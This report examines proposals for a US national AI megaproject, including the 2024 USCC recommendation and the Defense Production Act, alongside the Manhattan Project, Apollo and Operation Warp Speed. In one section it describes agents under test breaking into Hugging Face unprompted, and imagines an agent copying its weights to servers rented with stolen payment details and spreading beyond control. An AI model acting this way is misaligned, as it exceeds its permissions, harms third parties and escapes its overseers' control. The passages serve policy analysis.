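# Proposals for national AI megaprojects and the crises that could trigger them

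## What a national AI megaproject is, and how crises lead to new programs

A national AI megaproject is a program in which a government concentrates money, computing power and staff on advanced artificial intelligence, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. The idea entered mainstream US politics in November 2024, when a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Some proposals concern the later prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "super intelligence" much more loosely, as a name for AI in general. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, known as frontier labs, currently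 build the most capable models, so much of the debate about megaprojects is about what the state would do with these firms.

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) reduce a national AI megaproject to three features: the US government initiates it, it combines private AI resources such as computing power ("compute"), and investment in compute reaches a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They put the Manhattan Project's peak at about 0.4% of GDP and NASA's share at the height of Apollo at about 0.8%, or roughly $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

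This definition excludes private building programs of any size, because no government started them. It also excludes a large government AI budget spread over hundreds of university grants, because the resources aren't pooled. The size threshold is less precise. The two precedents differ by a factor of two, and Berg and Ho compare investment in compute alone with the full cost of historic programs, including salaries and buildings, so the figures give little more than an order of magnitude.

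### Degrees of state involvement

Most of what governments do about AI falls well short of a megaproject. The table ranks types of government involvement by how much control each gives the state.

| Degree | What the state does | What it can command |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Buys models or computing time as a customer | What the contract covers, and nothing that a firm declines to sell |
| Coordination | Brings firms and agencies together, offers data and sites, sets common goals | Its own agencies and laboratories; firms join by choice |
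| Subsidy | Pays part of the cost through grants, loans or purchase guarantees | The conditions that firms accept along with the money |
| Equity stake | Becomes part-owner of a firm | A shareholder's votes, plus any board seat or veto it has negotiated |
| Compulsory direction | Orders firms to serve government needs first, under the Defense Production Act | The order in which firms fill contracts, and who gets scarce goods |
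| Centralised project | Merges frontier AI development into one effort under direct state control | Staff, compute, research priorities and the decision to release a model |

State control of a company's work is different from state ownership of the company. A government that holds a tenth of a company's shares cannot use them to dictate what the company trains, while a compulsory order can redirect a factory's output without any change in ownership. A centralized project therefore doesn't require nationalization, which is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. The state could buy the labs, or it could leave them with their shareholders and direct the work through contracts and orders. A megaproject can also exist under milder degrees of state control if the funding is large enough and the firms agree to pool their resources.

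The Defense Production Act (DPA) is the main law for compelling private firms. Passed in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, it gives the president broad authority to direct certain private activities for national security, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The president can require firms to put government orders ahead of other customers' and can allocate scarce goods. Suppliers must fill orders with the highest rating, DX, before all others. Berg and Ho compare this with the AAA rating that gave the Manhattan Project top priority, and they suggest that an AI project could use the DPA to get its power plants built sooner.

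They also write, in a note, that the Act can be used to requisition resources and the means of generating energy, but the legislative history contradicts this. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act had seven titles and Congress renewed only three of them in 1953: Title I (priority and allocation powers), Title III (financing) and Title VII (general provisions). Congress let the power to requisition property expire, along with the powers to set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. A president can therefore order a chipmaker to serve a state AI project first but cannot use the DPA to seize its plant. The difference may feel slight to a firm whose whole output goes to the project, though the firm still owns the plant and gets paid.

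Most of these powers also expire unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the Act has had a sunset clause from the start and that only a few provisions are permanent. Taxpayers for Common Sense count at least 53 renewals and, in the last forty years, at least two lapses, the later one in October and November 2025. Congress then set a new end date of 30 September 2026. A pending bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add five years. On 22 October 2026, three weeks after the end date, President Trump invoked part of the Act to offer financial incentives for oil production, pipelines and storage, according to The Straits Times article *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Evidently the administration believed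 the financing power was still in force.

The oil memo shows how far the Act's use has spread. Recent administrations have invoked it for COVID-19 supplies, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and minerals. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties now use it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-wider notion of national defence. News that a president has invoked the DPA for AI could therefore refer to either a compulsory order or a subsidy that firms are free to refuse.

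### Outbreaks, breaches, attackers and worms

The crisis most often imagined as triggering a state takeover of AI involves AI agents, which are models that use software tools to run commands and visit websites with little step-by-step instruction. Developers test agents in a closed environment. In a containment breach, agents leave that environment but their developer can still stop them. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before OpenAI moved to contain them.

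In a rogue AI outbreak, agents run and copy themselves on computers that neither their developer nor any other responsible party controls. Suppose an agent copies its own weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, to cloud servers rented with stolen payment details. It starts new copies there, and those copies search for more servers. The developer could stop a mere breach by switching off every machine it owns, but these agents would keep running on the other servers.

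Outsiders could easily confuse either event with an attack by people who use AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it judged to be working for the Chinese state, had used its Claude model in an intrusion campaign against about thirty organisations. A person picked the targets and could have called off the operation. An ordinary software worm copies itself as an outbreak would, and nobody controls it once it is loose, but it follows fixed instructions. The Morris worm, written by a graduate student, crippled thousands of computers on the early internet in 1988 until administrators closed the holes it used. An AI agent that finds one hole closed can look for another. However, a worm is tiny and runs on almost anything, whereas a frontier model needs servers with expensive specialised chips, which limits where copies could run.

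What a government should do after a crisis depends partly on whether human attackers or uncontrolled agents caused it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates misuse by people from loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals. An outbreak of uncontrolled agents would be much less severe than that, since authorities might still be able to remove the copies. The agenda rates several possible futures on both risks. It rates the risk of misuse high if governments leave private labs largely alone and low under a US national project, and it lists limited spread of the technology among that project's advantages. It rates the risk of loss of control high in both futures.

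These ratings are judgements, and the two authors want a worldwide halt to frontier AI, so they have little reason to rate a national project favourably. They do grant that it could impose safeguards centrally. But whether or not a halt is the right conclusion, keeping the models in one guarded facility keeps them away from terrorists and does not by itself make them controllable. A serious attack by people using AI would therefore be a better argument for a centralised project than an outbreak of rogue AI would be.

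### How a crisis becomes a program

Governments do not always choose the response with the better argument. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the most widely used account of how they choose in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people in US health and transport policy. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that compete for officials' attention; proposals that specialists inside and outside government draft and refine whether or not anyone is asking for them; and politics, meaning elections, the public mood and who holds office. Change becomes possible when the three streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes such a window as an often fleeting opportunity.

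Because the window is short, the proposal usually has to exist beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention tends to shift to another problem before officials can work through options from scratch. They write that many windows open, but "most close before anyone has the chance to exploit them". Those who do exploit them are often what Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and resources in a favoured solution and attach it to whatever problem has just caught the public's attention. The connection between the solution and the problem can be loose. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, cites George W. Bush and Dick Cheney, who used the political climate after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to argue for a link between Saddam Hussein and Al-Qaeda, and so for the invasion of Iraq.

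Proposals for a state AI project have circulated since 2024, as have rival proposals, including a worldwide halt. An outbreak would provide a problem for these proposals to address, but a state project would still need a president and a Congress that wanted it. The outbreak would also open the policy window to the rival proposals.

John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" broadly for a sudden jolt that can open a window, such as a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, affects or could affect a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at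 virtually the same time. He called such events "potential" because only their later effect on the political agenda shows whether they focused attention.

An outbreak that shut down one city's hospitals in an afternoon would meet all of these conditions, but copies that spread quietly for months would meet few of them. The condition that people learn of the event simultaneously is especially hard for an AI crisis to meet, since a developer may detect trouble in its own systems long before outsiders hear of it. Petridou and colleagues distinguish fast-burning crises from creeping ones, and an outbreak could be either.

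Even a true focusing event does not guarantee policy change. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most such events change which issues dominate a policy field, and that interest groups often try to widen the issue or contain it. In a later working paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland revised his earlier view that events teach people about the "real" problem. He argued that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. He also observed that advocates of change hurry while the alarm lasts, and their opponents slow things down until the likely costs of acting become clear. A megaproject that costs a noticeable share of GDP would be very vulnerable to this kind of delay.

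*Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) found that crises set off "framing contests", in which governments and their critics compete to interpret what happened, who was responsible and what lesson follows. Each camp tries to escape blame and to advance or defend the policies it already supported. After a rogue AI outbreak, the response would probably depend on what people thought had gone wrong. If they blamed one careless company, fines and stricter testing would seem the natural remedy. The case for a state takeover would look strong if they thought the industry could not control its own products, and the case for a halt would look strong if they thought nobody could control the technology. A camp that suspected a foreign government would call for developing AI faster to stay ahead of rivals. In the first days, the available facts might fit all four interpretations.

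These theories are not a forecasting method. DeLeo and colleagues report complaints that scholars apply Kingdon's terms inconsistently, and Birkland concedes that his own theory, like Kingdon's, works only in retrospect. But the theories do suggest what to look for, and four questions make it possible to compare wartime programs with present-day proposals.

Four questions help describe a program. The first is who asked for it, which identifies the policy entrepreneurs and shows whether their plan was ready before the crisis. The second is what event prompted it, and whether that event called for this program or advocates attached the program to it. The third is what money and legal power the state put in. The budget and the statute matter more than the name, because a president can announce a new Manhattan Project and commit nothing beyond coordination. The fourth is what safety provisions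 the program had, meaning binding rules, bodies or resources to keep the AI secure, under human control and answerable to law. A company's voluntary promise does not count, because the company can withdraw it.

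## How crises produced the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, Apollo landed people on the Moon, and Operation Warp Speed brought COVID-19 vaccines to the US public in 2020. The US government launched or greatly enlarged each program in response to a crisis, but much of the technical groundwork existed before it committed large sums of money. The Manhattan Project has particular weight in the AI debate, where, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out over dozens of other analogies.

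### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt with the help of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled fascism in Europe. The previous December, chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and said he believed the German government was supporting the research. The outbreak of war in September delayed delivery, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about the money. At breakfast the next morning he agreed to explore the idea because he did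 not want to risk Hitler being the only one with such a bomb.

The resulting Advisory Committee on Uranium had almost no money. It first met on 21 October 1939, and its first report led the government to spend $6,000 in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010). Private foundations paid for most uranium research in those two years. Even Enrico Fermi, who was working with Szilard to produce a chain reaction, thought in 1939 that an atomic bomb was unlikely.

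Vannevar Bush, an engineer who headed the Carnegie Institution, did much to turn this into a program. He wanted a national organisation for military science, and by June 1940 he had cleared the idea with the armed forces and won over Roosevelt's closest adviser. With France about to fall, Bush needed less than ten minutes with the president to get approval for a National Defense Research Committee, which he would lead and which absorbed the uranium work. This closely fits John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, since a finished proposal, a well-connected advocate and an alarming event were all present in the same week. A year later, six days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Roosevelt created the larger Office of Scientific Research and Development, and Bush now reported to him directly.

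Bush still had no evidence that a bomb could be ready in time to matter. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences in 1941 disappointed him. In May the academy expected no bomb before 1945, and in July it promised no immediate applications. A few days after the July review, he received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists studying nuclear weapons for the British government. The committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits the MAUD report with turning the American effort around, because it contained specific plans from scientists whom Bush and Roosevelt trusted.

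Roosevelt made a limited decision to pursue the bomb when Bush brought him the British findings on 9 October 1941, two months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development and to find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to start production without further permission. In November, a third academy review put the cost of separating enough uranium-235 at $50–100 million. Roosevelt returned that report with a handwritten "OK" on 19 January 1942, after the country had entered the war.

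The attack changed the scale of the work more than its direction. Gosling writes that the project had previously lacked money and deadlines, but by spring 1942 it had plenty of money and was short of time. In May the project's leaders could not tell which of four methods for producing bomb material would work, so they recommended pushing all four towards full production. Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction, and the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. Colonel Leslie Groves took command on 17 September. Within two days he had acted to secure a production site in Tennessee and obtained a higher priority rating for materials. Private companies such as DuPont designed and built much of the plant.

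On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved full-scale factories and $500 million. The Army's share of the proposed budget for 1943, drawn up months earlier, had been $54 million. The project eventually cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The original estimate was roughly $148 million, though it covered 1942 to 1944 and the final figure runs to 1946. Few people could object to the increase, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for a project they knew nothing about.

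### Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Congress responded in July 1958 by creating NASA, which began work on 1 October. (The Congressional Research Service dates both the launch and the start of NASA's work a year too late.) It took another crisis for the United States to start a lunar program.

NASA staff began planning a Moon landing without waiting for a crisis. Logsdon's *Project Apollo*, a history published by NASA, describes a planning committee that met in May 1959 to choose a long-term goal for human spaceflight. George Low, who ran human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, favoured a Moon landing with intermediate steps, partly "because this approach will be easier to sell". The committee adopted the landing as its goal in June, and NASA's plan that December scheduled it for after 1970. President Dwight Eisenhower was not interested.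 When a panel of his science advisers estimated in December 1960 that a landing would cost $26–38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the preliminary Apollo flights, he replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels" for it.

Low kept planning anyway. On 7 February 1961, less than three weeks after John F. Kennedy took office, his working group reported that a Moon landing needed no scientific breakthrough, could happen between 1968 and 1971, and would cost $7 billion. Kennedy hesitated too, and in March he approved $114 million for larger rockets but refused to restore money for the Apollo spacecraft.

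On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Two days later Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, told Kennedy that catching up might take a crash program like the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion. On 17 April Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency landed at the Bay of Pigs to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy declined to send US forces to rescue the failing invasion, and Logsdon writes that the United States looked weak to much of the world.

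In his *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961), dated 20 April, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson whether any space program promised "dramatic results in which we could win", and suggested several candidates. Dryden, in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, ruled out a race to put a laboratory in orbit, because Soviet flights had already demonstrated most of what it required. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun thought the odds were good for a Moon landing because it needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had flown, so their lead would count for little. The difficulty of the project was therefore part of its appeal. Johnson's *Evaluation of Space Program* (1961), dated 28 April, named a landing by 1966 or 1967 as a contest the country could win.

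NASA and the Defense Department recommended the landing on 8 May, and Kennedy announced it to Congress on 25 May. Congress approved an extra $549 million with little opposition. Together with the March increase, this raised NASA's budget 89% above the previous year's. In 1962 Kennedy also gave Apollo a DX rating. That November he still said that only the chance of beating the Soviets justified such spending, telling NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I'm not that interested in space."

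Apollo cost $19.4 billion over fourteen fiscal years, more than Low had estimated but less than Eisenhower's advisers had. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's peak spending at 0.4% of GDP, half the figure Berg and Ho give for NASA as a whole.

### Operation Warp Speed

Companies were already developing vaccines when the government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. They had begun exploratory research in January, after the first US cases of COVID-19, and the first clinical trials had started by the end of March. Some firms could reuse data from earlier vaccines that worked in the same way. In April, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, including Peter Marks, head of vaccine regulation at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drew up a plan to speed the work. The health department and the Department of Defense ran the program together. The program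 aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

The main obstacle was financial. A company normally waits for good trial results before paying for mass production, because a failed vaccine would leave it with a useless stockpile. Under Warp Speed the government took on much of this risk so firms could manufacture during the trials. If a vaccine failed, taxpayers would lose the money, but nobody would receive the doses. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) shows that the health and defense departments made production awards for six vaccines between July and November 2020. One award went to Pfizer, which took no federal money for development but agreed in July to supply 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, which the government would pay only if the FDA authorised the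 vaccine.

The six vaccines used three technologies so that the failure of one would not end the whole effort. The Manhattan Project had hedged in the same way with its four production methods. Compulsion played a smaller part, though by December 2020 the government had used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories. Americans received the first shots on 14 December, sooner than for any previous vaccine, but production fell well short of the target. By the end of January the companies with authorised vaccines had released 63.7 million doses.

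Agencies had obligated about $13 billion to Operation Warp Speed by the end of 2020. That was roughly 0.06% of that year's US GDP of about $21 trillion, far below the level of spending that defines a megaproject. The government also left research and ownership with the companies. Warp Speed is therefore a precedent for a crisis program built on purchases and subsidies, but a poor one for a centralised project.

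### Safety provisions

The Manhattan Project's earliest and strictest safeguards were for security. In 1940, before the government had any plan to build a bomb, Bush barred foreign-born scientists from his uranium committee and stopped publication of uranium research. Safeguards against accidents depended much more on the judgement of the people doing the work.

The best-known example is the calculation on igniting the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The reaction could spread around the planet only if the heated air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, also in the group, soon concluded that this was extremely unlikely.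 *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, argues in detail that the losses would always exceed the gains. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan, and still describes further work as highly desirable.

The scientists took the danger seriously before the first test, and they were right about the physics. But no rule required the calculation, and no outside body could have stopped the test if the answer had been less reassuring. Groves handled a smaller scare in much the same way. In November 1942 he learned that the physicist Arthur Compton was building an experimental reactor under a stadium in Chicago without having told him. According to Gosling, Groves and a committee of scientists, including Oppenheimer, spent several days satisfying themselves that the chain reaction would not run out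 of control. Compton's team started the reactor on 2 December, and it ran safely.

Other precautions came only after deaths. At Los Alamos, Harry Daghlian in 1945 and Louis Slotin in 1946 received fatal doses of radiation while assembling nuclear material by hand. The laboratory then switched to doing this work by remote control. Legal accountability also came late, in 1946, when Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission.

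Kennedy made safety part of Apollo's goal when he promised to land a man on the Moon and return him "safely to the earth". A fire on 27 January 1967 still killed the three astronauts aboard Apollo 1 (John F. Kennedy Presidential Library, 2020).

The fire broke out during a launch rehearsal. The cabin held pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not open it against the pressure. NASA had used pure oxygen on earlier spacecraft without a fire. After this fire, it fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material and added nitrogen to the cabin air on the launch pad. Congress created a panel of outside experts to review NASA's safety. None of these changes required new science, and NASA could have made them before anyone died.

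NASA did prepare for one unlikely catastrophe without a prior accident, but it took years of pressure from outsiders. In 1962 the National Academy of Sciences recommended that astronauts and lunar samples be quarantined in case the Moon harboured organisms that could harm life on Earth, a danger that never appeared. NASA did little until the academy's scientists raised the matter again in 1964, according to Logsdon. By 1965 it had accepted the need for a quarantine laboratory, and in 1966 it set up an interagency committee to write the rules. In March 1969, four months before the first landing, critics were still complaining to Congress that NASA was not applying the rules carefully enough.

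Warp Speed began with the strongest safeguard of the three programs, a regulator with the legal power to refuse the product. GAO found that companies overlapped trial phases and ran some animal studies alongside human trials, but all of them collected early safety data from small groups before starting large trials. In June 2020 the FDA said it expected a vaccine to be at least 50% effective. The first two vaccines authorised were about 95% effective, and researchers had monitored participants for about two months after their second dose. These standards grew out of earlier failures. Congress first required vaccine makers to hold federal licences in 1902, after contaminated diphtheria antitoxin killed thirteen children in St. Louis.

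The companies also had a liability shield from the start. In March 2020, the health secretary used a 2005 law to protect makers and distributors of COVID-19 countermeasures from most lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation program instead. The shield encouraged firms to take part, but it also removed one of their ordinary reasons for caution. The arrangement was defensible because the FDA could still refuse to authorize a vaccine.

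### What the three triggers had in common

An outside threat triggered each project: a hostile state at war for the Manhattan Project, a rival's success in space for Apollo, and a virus for Operation Warp Speed. A threat could have this effect even if it was less serious than it looked. Gosling writes that Germany was little closer to an atomic bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, but Allied fears of a German bomb lasted until 1944.

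The government also had a plan at hand each time, and it responded faster when the plan was more developed. Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing six weeks after Gagarin's flight, because NASA had spent two years working out how to do it. Roosevelt took more than three years to get from Einstein's letter to full-scale factories, because in 1939 nobody knew how to build an atomic bomb.

Finally, the government could answer each threat by building something specific and could tell when it had succeeded. The energy crisis of the 1970s had no such remedy. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the government wanted energy that was secure, clean and commercially viable, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal energy research spending peaked at only 0.1% of GDP, and that many observers consider the effort less successful than the Manhattan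 Project or Apollo. The comparison is useful because the three famous programs are a biased sample. People remember them because they produced something, and easily forget crises that led to no program.

None of the three crises was an accident with the technology the program went on to build. Nuclear fission and large rockets alarmed U.S. officials because a rival might master them first, and vaccines had no part in causing the pandemic. Developing the technology faster was therefore a plausible response. It would be a less obvious response to an outbreak of rogue AI, because the technology itself would be causing the damage.

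## The 2024 commission recommendation for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to monitor and report annually on how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, according to USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission holds hearings, publishes research and makes recommendations, but it cannot fund programs, issue orders or pass laws. Tong wrote in the Reuters article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commission is known for hawkish proposals.

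### What the commission asked for

The commission published its 2024 report on 19 November, two weeks after Donald Trump won his second term. The members approved it unanimously, according to *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024). No particular event prompted the report, since the commission has to produce one every year. In the first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commission asks lawmakers to set up and fund a program modelled on the Manhattan Project, aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) called this the commission's top recommendation, but the list follows the order of the report's chapters, so first place is weak evidence of how strongly the members felt.

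The commission proposed that Congress take two actions. The first was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time. With multiyear authority, an agency can commit to buying from a company for several years, and the company can borrow against that commitment to build. The second was to direct the defence secretary to give a top-priority DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The commission did not name a sum, a lead agency or a deadline.

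The recommendation also left the goal unclear. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched human capabilities in every domain would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Without a clear goal like NASA's Moon landing, the program's managers would have had trouble telling when they were finished.

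The idea came from Michael Kuiken, a commissioner and former Senate aide. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), he recalled that he "put this idea on the table". He said the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He also said the Manhattan Project and Apollo were contracts with industry. However, the contractors who worked on the bomb answered to General Groves. Kuiken described no equivalent of Groves, and nothing in the recommendation would merge the labs or put the state in charge of their research. The proposal combined procurement with compulsory priority for orders, which fell well short of the centralised project its name suggested, though with enough money it could still have become a megaproject.

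### What a DX rating would do

Suppose a federal AI project orders 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, from Nvidia, which has already promised its output for the next year to cloud companies. An ordinary order would go to the back of the queue. If the order carries a DX rating, Nvidia has to accept it and make unrated customers wait. If Nvidia cannot meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can manage. It must also pass the rating on to its suppliers, and they to theirs, so a circuit board maker would have to prioritize the boards for these GPUs. The government pays the usual price. The cloud companies get their chips late and cannot win damages from Nvidia for the delay, because the Defense Production Act protects firms that obey a rated order.

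The rating is much less effective abroad. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them, and a US priority order does not bind a factory in Taiwan. Nvidia would have to send the first finished chips to the project, but the US government could not order TSMC to make more.

A data centre needs large transformers to draw power from the grid, and buyers can wait years for delivery. A DX rating would let the data centre get its transformers before an electricity company that had ordered earlier, perhaps to replace a failing unit. The rating would not increase production, so the queue would get shorter only if somebody also paid for more transformers to be made. A DX rating also provides no funding, although MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it would give AI programs top funding.

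The commission's wording could also weaken the DX rating. "Items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover nearly every server, chip and cooling unit that an AI company buys, whereas Kennedy gave DX status to Apollo, a program with a single purpose. If all those orders had the same rating, none would have priority over the others, and they would compete on equal terms with orders for the few military programs that already hold DX status, such as nuclear missiles.

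Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, still considered the power enormous. In *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay published on Hyperdimensional the week of the report, he noted that a DX rating does not let the government seize private property. But he thought it would put the government first in line for every GPU Nvidia sells, the GPUs already installed in cloud companies' data centres, and every model from a company doing AGI research. He thought this came close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the race required. He is right about supplies, since officials could, for example, buy computing time on installed GPUs ahead of other customers. They would gain much less control over research, because a priority rating gives them no say in what OpenAI trains next or whether it releases the result.

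### Where the idea came from

The best-known earlier version of the idea is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the labs to enter a joint venture with cloud companies and the government more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The project would be centralised in everything except formal ownership.

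Aschenbrenner also predicted what would make the US government take AGI seriously. AI companies' revenue would soar, and AI agents would begin to do office work. At some point there would be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies in the leading labs might add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood would turn grave, and officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

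In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that Trump's allies had drafted a second version, an executive order that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, review AI regulation they considered burdensome, and create industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. The projects would have been several defence programs rather than one race to AGI.

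The commission's text cites neither source, so any direct influence is a guess. But by November 2024 the comparison with the Manhattan Project was familiar among people who advise on AI and defence. In John Kingdon's terms, a proposal was already in circulation before any crisis. The commission adopted the idea of a race to AGI but left out the guarded site. Aschenbrenner had wanted the state involved partly because he thought no start-up could keep the technology out of Chinese hands or be trusted with superintelligence.

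By December 2026 some of what Aschenbrenner described had happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without being told to, which is close to his example of autonomous hacking. There was also an espionage scare, although it concerned a chip company. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties responded by pushing for investigations and stricter controls on chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). No government project on Aschenbrenner's model existed, and few people in Congress seemed to want one. His deadline is still a year or two away, so the forecast could yet come true.

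### The case for racing, and the missing evidence

Supporters of the program cited competition with China. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He argued that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken said at a hearing on the report that if China reached AGI first, the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

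The argument assumes that being first to AGI matters enormously and that China is trying to be first. The report provides little support for either premise. The relevant chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes heavy Chinese investment in AI, including military uses such as autonomous vehicles and decision-making. But according to its key findings, the United States leads in AI models, in total computing power and, together with its allies, in advanced chips. None of the findings mentions a Chinese drive for AGI. The chapter also attributes some of China's difficulties to "inefficiencies inherent in its state-directed innovation system", which is in tension with the commission's own proposal for a state-directed race, though the commission also credits Chinese state support with clear successes in some industries.

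The journalist Garrison Lovely made the lack of evidence his main criticism on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the recommendations to race for it. Lovely read the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as an ambitious industrial policy rather than an attempt to build a machine smarter than any human. He compared Helberg's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist. He asked Helberg for his evidence and got no reply.

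Lovely also listed technical mistakes, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a passage that called OpenAI a model. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter, but they have little bearing on China's intentions. His point about evidence is stronger, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't racing. Congress funds the commission to monitor China, so if its staff had found signs of a race to AGI, the obvious place to present them was the report that recommended joining that race.

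Ball criticized the plan's lack of detail. The recommendation is a few sentences long, and he found no fuller account of the policy in the report. He thought it read like a late insertion, perhaps meant to test the public's reaction. He listed many questions that the commission had not addressed, including who would lead the program, whether the top labs would merge, and, if so, who would choose between their different technical approaches. He also asked whether the many foreign citizens who work at these labs could stay, whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it, and why a government pursuing antitrust cases against the largest technology companies would want to pool their resources.

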